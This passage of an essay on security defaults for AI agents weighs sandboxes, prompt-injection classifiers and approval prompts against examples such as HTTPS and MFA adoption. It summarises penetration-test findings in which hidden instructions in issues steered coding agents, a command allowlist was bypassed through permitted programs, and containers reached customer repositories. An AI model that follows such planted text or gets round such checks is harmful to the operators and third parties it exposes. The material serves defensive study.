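| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

By default, the classifier skips seven types of action, including writing files and sending email, and the language model checks those instead. At maximum security, the classifier checks every action. Its developers had trained it on the text of prompt injections, and it misclassified ordinary file changes and emails as attacks, causing 14 of the 18 false alarms. The other four came from the language model, whose verdicts can vary from run to run.

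The maximum security setting stopped three more attacks but also blocked 18 more ordinary actions. Ordinary actions far outnumber attacks in real use. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and these rates hold, the stricter setting causes about 336,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack it stops, so few operators would keep it on.

The 98.9% is probably too optimistic, because Fokou built both the checker and the test. After the first runs revealed gaps, Fokou added rules to close them, including 17 patterns for shell attacks, and then reported the final results. An adaptive attacker would look for gaps that remain. Zero false alarms in 50 actions is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 7.1%, or about 14 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 200 actions a day. The 36% is more credible, since it counts against the author's own product.

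In an earlier trial, Fokou gave the attacks to three models in the normal way, and all three refused every attack whether the checker was on or off. An operator who ran that trial would see the checker's delays but no benefit. Most operators are in this position most of the time, because a protection outside the model has a visible benefit only when the model fails.

### Copied settings and inherited defaults

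The community templates that Zhang and colleagues collected keep OpenClaw's default of no sandbox. Template writers have little reason to add one, because a template that needs Docker won't work on every machine.

Developers inherit defaults in the same way. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes a problem that the company OX Security disclosed in April 2026. MCP's official development kits passed a start-up command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it, and every server built with those kits inherited this behaviour. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the protocol assumes the settings file is trustworthy, so application developers have to add the safeguards. One proposed fix would have broken the way every existing server of this type starts.

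*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar assumption among the developers of a proprietary platform for building agents. They imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. The platform ran users' code in containers with no restrictions on outgoing connections, and data from one session could persist into later ones. When each party leaves security to the next, responsibility can fall to a user who doesn't know that anyone was relying on them.

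### Attention to the wrong boundary

Most of the OpenClaw backups in the GitHub survey had gateway authentication but none of the other protections the researchers looked for. OpenClaw's own security model may encourage this. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions* (2026) describes a flaw that let people with permission to approve commands also approve plugin actions. According to the notice, OpenClaw still trusts authenticated operators and installed plugins unless something crosses a separate boundary, such as a sandbox. Operators who think this way will focus on who can connect rather than what the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues also find that the sandbox is less prominent than command restrictions in OpenClaw's documentation and settings.

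Experience with older software can mislead developers too. Eykholt and colleagues tested a coding assistant whose developers relied on cloud infrastructure that had previously hosted ordinary applications. Those applications had fixed functions, whereas an agent can write and run new code that a stranger suggests. The testers used the assistant's container to reach storage that held copies of the repositories customers had connected to the assistant.

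### Harm to other people

An operator who weighs only their own costs will turn on a protection if

reduction in the chance of an attack × own loss > cost of the protection

Suppose a sandbox costs $1,000 a year to maintain and lowers the yearly chance of infection by five percentage points. If an infection would cost the operator $10,000, the sandbox saves them an average of $500 a year, so they leave it off. If the infected agent would also do $40,000 of damage to others, the sandbox saves those people an average of $2,000 a year. The total saving of $2,500 makes the sandbox worth having, but the operator has no financial reason to count the part that goes to others.

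Command restriction had this weakness in the AgentWorm tests, where it protected the owner's machine but hardly slowed the spread to others.

Bucknall and colleagues describe similar incentives in internet security. DNSSEC, which lets computers verify entries in the internet's directory of names, dates from 2005, but its adoption is still below 10 percent, partly because adopting it brings little benefit until others do too. A sandbox protects its owner immediately, so this problem probably explains less of the low use of sandboxes than of DNSSEC, though making sandboxes easier to use wouldn't solve it completely.

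### Opt-in, warn, turn on or enforce

A vendor or administrator has four main choices for a protection.

| Choice | For | Against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it opt-in | Existing work continues, and people with unusual needs can decide for themselves | People who never open the settings stay unprotected | OpenClaw's sandbox |
| Warn | People learn of the risk when they make the choice | A warning blocks nothing, and people may stop reading it | OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels |
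| Turn it on by default | It protects people who do nothing, and others can still opt out | It may break existing work, and annoyed users may turn off more than they need to | Claude Code's auto mode |
| Enforce it | It also covers careless users, and can protect third parties | Users have no way out when it fails or doesn't fit the task | A company's managed settings |

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* defends leaving a protection opt-in. The protection is a new mode that runs commands on the allowlist immediately and has a model review the rest. The reviewing model can allow a low-risk command once, and anything doubtful goes to a person. The developers are testing this mode in public and may later make it the default for more users, but they write, "We are not changing the default today." They want to protect people without taking choices away from operators, and point out that running without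 prompts is useful when the agent is already in an external sandbox. That is a good reason to let operators turn prompts off, but a weaker reason to have them off by default, because someone who can build an external sandbox can also change a setting.

OpenAI has a stronger case for keeping Lockdown Mode opt-in. It says most users don't need the mode, which removes useful features such as live web access. If it were on by default, many people would probably turn it off at once. OpenAI also argues that users should be able to accept the remaining risks of network features. It labels those features and plans to remove each label once better security reduces the risk enough. These arguments are less convincing for protections that still allow most tasks.

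Sandboxes also need upkeep, and a vendor that turns one on for everyone must decide whether the agent should still run when the sandbox can't start. Stopping the agent prevents some customers from working, while letting it continue leaves them unprotected.

Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to ship with its sandbox on by default. In their tests, it was the only built-in control that stopped the worm from persisting and spreading. Their survey may have missed some sandboxes, but the recommendation doesn't depend on adoption being zero. More importantly, they didn't measure how much ordinary work the sandbox prevents, which would affect how many operators turned it off.

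The AI Now Institute goes further, recommending against any agent that reads untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It also discourages relying on human approval where people are under time pressure. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted code for security problems, and showed that the code's author could use the agent to run commands on the user's machine.

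Taken literally, this advice rules out the task in the README scenario under any settings. The demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but not how often it does, and the sandbox experiments show that isolation can greatly limit the damage. The advice makes the most sense where even one successful attack would be intolerable, and the institute singles out national security and critical infrastructure.

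### How HTTPS became normal

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. The standard was ready in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, according to Bucknall and colleagues. For years HTTPS was common mainly for financial transactions, where payment-card rules required it. Other sites lost little by not using it, and adopting it meant buying a certificate and going through a difficult installation.

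Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread:

- Let's Encrypt provided certificates more cheaply and simply.
- Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites.
- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Each change addressed a different obstacle. Cheaper certificates lowered the cost, and warnings gave site owners a reason to care about their visitors' risk. The federal requirement applied whether or not an agency saw a benefit. The changes came within a few years of one another, and this historical account doesn't measure their effects, so it can't show which mattered most.

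For agents, Bucknall and colleagues suggest free automated scanning of MCP servers, development kits that warn about unverified servers, and certification requirements from governments and large companies. They admit that the MCP specification still lacks many of the necessary security features, which leaves little for certification to require.

Agents should be easier to protect than web traffic in one respect, because an operator can turn on a sandbox without anyone else's cooperation, while HTTPS works only if both the website and the browser support it. But they may be harder to protect in other respects. Nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following planted text, whereas encryption already worked and people were just slow to adopt it. There may also be less time to change the defaults, because changing them gets harder as more software depends on them. MCP had more than 70,000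 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

Wide adoption of a control doesn't help if the control is faulty. MCP introduced optional authorisation in March 2025. In a study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers with authorisation had a flaw in how they registered client programs. MCP moved to a different method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

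### What default-on multi-factor authentication achieved

Multi-factor authentication requires people to log in with both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone. Large companies have offered it both as an option and as a default, so there are some figures on the effect of turning a protection on by default.

When Microsoft first offered multi-factor authentication to its office customers, fewer than 2% of monthly active users had it, according to Miller (2025). In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on "security defaults" for new customer organisations. These require multi-factor authentication and block older login methods that don't support it. By May 2022 they covered more than 30 million organisations, and Weinert reports that most left them on. One figure is for users and the other is for organisations, but together they are good evidence that a default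 greatly increases use.

The effect on attacks is less certain. Weinert reports that organisations with security defaults experienced 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers as a whole. This may understate the difference, because the larger group includes the protected organisations. If half of all customers had the defaults on, the protected half would experience 89% less compromise than the other half. But the comparison may also overstate the effect, because Microsoft didn't assign the setting at random. The protected organisations were mostly new customers, who probably had fewer old systems and fewer leaked passwords. The defaults also block older login methods, so Microsoft can't attribute the whole difference to multi-factor authentication.

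Google's figure has similar problems. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification and saw a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among them. According to 9to5Google, the decrease is "compared to those not enrolled", so it is a difference between two groups rather than a change over time. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) notes that automatic enrolment began with accounts that already had suitable settings, whose owners may already have been more careful than other users.

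Both figures come from companies reporting on their own products, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. But the known ways of stealing passwords give good reason to expect one.

For agents, the evidence about adoption is more useful than the 50% and 80% figures. Most people will probably keep a default-on sandbox if it doesn't disrupt their work. But a sandbox affects every command and may block a task completely, so more people may opt out of it than of a second login step, which takes a few seconds and suits almost every account. How much a sandbox reduces harm will also depend on the attack, since it doesn't stop every kind.

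When Microsoft extended its security defaults to existing customers in 2022, it started with those who weren't using older login methods, so the change would break less. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or opt out, and customers can still turn the defaults off.

However, the defaults came as a single package. The Register (2020) called them "all or nothing" because an organisation that wanted more detailed access rules had to turn the defaults off. Some customers who opted out were therefore adding protection. Likewise, a vendor that counts how many people turn off a sandbox would need to know whether they replaced it with a stricter one.

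### What official guidance asks for

An agent whose main protections are opt-in would fall short of the secure-by-default definition from CISA and its partners. But that definition is guidance and doesn't require vendors to change anything. The 2026 advice on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners isn't binding either.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief calls agent security a shared responsibility of developers, deployers, tool providers and users. It says that deployers can use sandboxes, give agents only the access they need, and monitor them for unusual behaviour. Users decide which tasks and permissions to give an agent. Following the brief is voluntary, and it doesn't ask vendors to turn on any particular protection by default. The forum's members develop AI, so they have an interest in continuing to choose the defaults themselves.

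The forum's most specific suggestion is that, for higher-risk uses, no agent should have all three properties that Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" because they are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The forum acknowledges that this makes agents less useful and leaves deployers to weigh the trade-off.

MCP's specification puts even more responsibility on users. Bucknall and colleagues report that it requires users to explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations. This is unrealistic for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, given how people answer permission prompts.

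Binding requirements have often come from organisations with power over a particular system or market. Payment-card companies required HTTPS, and the US government required it on its own websites. Kim also mentions a US executive order that requires government agencies to use multi-factor authentication. A company can likewise enforce settings on its employees' machines or require secure defaults in its vendor contracts.

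### A decision for a small team

Suppose four people maintain an open-source web service. Their agent reads bug reports that anyone can post as public issues. It reproduces each bug, writes a fix and deploys it with a credential that gives access to the live service. The team makes 12 releases a month.

An attacker needs only an account that can post an issue, and might want to steal the credential or get harmful code into the service. The agent has all three properties of the lethal trifecta because it reads strangers' text, holds a credential and can post replies.

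Eykholt and colleagues tested a coding assistant that a repository owner started by adding a tag to an issue. Its developers treated the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could write instructions that the owner couldn't see and the agent still received. The assistant also had a command allowlist, which failed because some permitted programs could run other commands. An attacker could practise in a private repository first, because the assistant was publicly available and gave detailed replies to failed attempts.

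The team considers four arrangements. The time for approvals is based on an assumed 21 working days a month and the 20 to 30 minutes a day that the OpenClaw operator reported. The time for releases is based on an assumed ten minutes of review per release.

| Arrangement | What an injection could reach | Regular cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, with a person approving commands | The credential, if the person approves the wrong command | 7 to 10.5 hours a month |
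| One agent, with an automatic reviewer | The credential, if the reviewer misses the command | Some false alarms |
| One agent in a sandbox that contains the credential | The credential and the live service, but not the rest of the machine | Upkeep |
| An agent in a sandbox without the credential, and a separate release step | The contents of the sandbox and the changes the agent proposes | 2 hours a month, plus upkeep |

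In the third arrangement, the sandbox doesn't protect the credential, which is the most valuable thing the agent has. The arrangement would still look good in an audit, because the sandbox is on and working. Turning sandboxes on by default wouldn't protect the credential either, since a vendor can't know which credentials a particular team's agent could do without.

The team chooses the fourth arrangement, with these settings:

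1. *Credential.* A release service that the agent can't reach holds the deployment credential. The team also replaces the old credential, in case someone has already copied it.
2. *Sandbox.* Each issue gets a new container, which the team deletes afterwards. The agent doesn't run if the container can't start.
3. *Network and access.* The container can connect only to the code host and a package server. The agent's access token lets it comment and propose changes in this one repository, but not accept them. Since attackers can read public comments, the container holds no other secrets.
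4. *Trigger.* Adding a tag starts the analysis but doesn't approve anything the agent does afterwards.
5. *Release.* A person reads the changed code, including any new packages, and starts the release. The agent's own summary isn't enough, because an injection could have influenced it.
6. *Enforcement.* One member of the team controls these settings, so a colleague in a hurry can't relax them.

The team then tests the settings with a dummy credential on the host machine. From inside the container, the agent's tools should fail to read the credential, connect to example.com or accept a harmless change. Posting an ordinary comment should work.

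An attacker could still get the agent to propose harmful code that looks like a reasonable fix. If this happens ten times a year and the reviewer catches eight, two harmful changes reach the live service. The team could ask for a second reviewer when a change affects logins, payments or the release process.

The AI Now Institute would advise against even this arrangement, because the agent still reads untrusted text and runs code. To follow its advice more closely, the team could reproduce the bugs themselves and use the agent only to sort and summarise issues. That would be a better choice for a service that holds medical records. For an ordinary web service, letting the agent run code in a disposable container with no secrets is a reasonable risk, provided someone actually reads the changes before each release.
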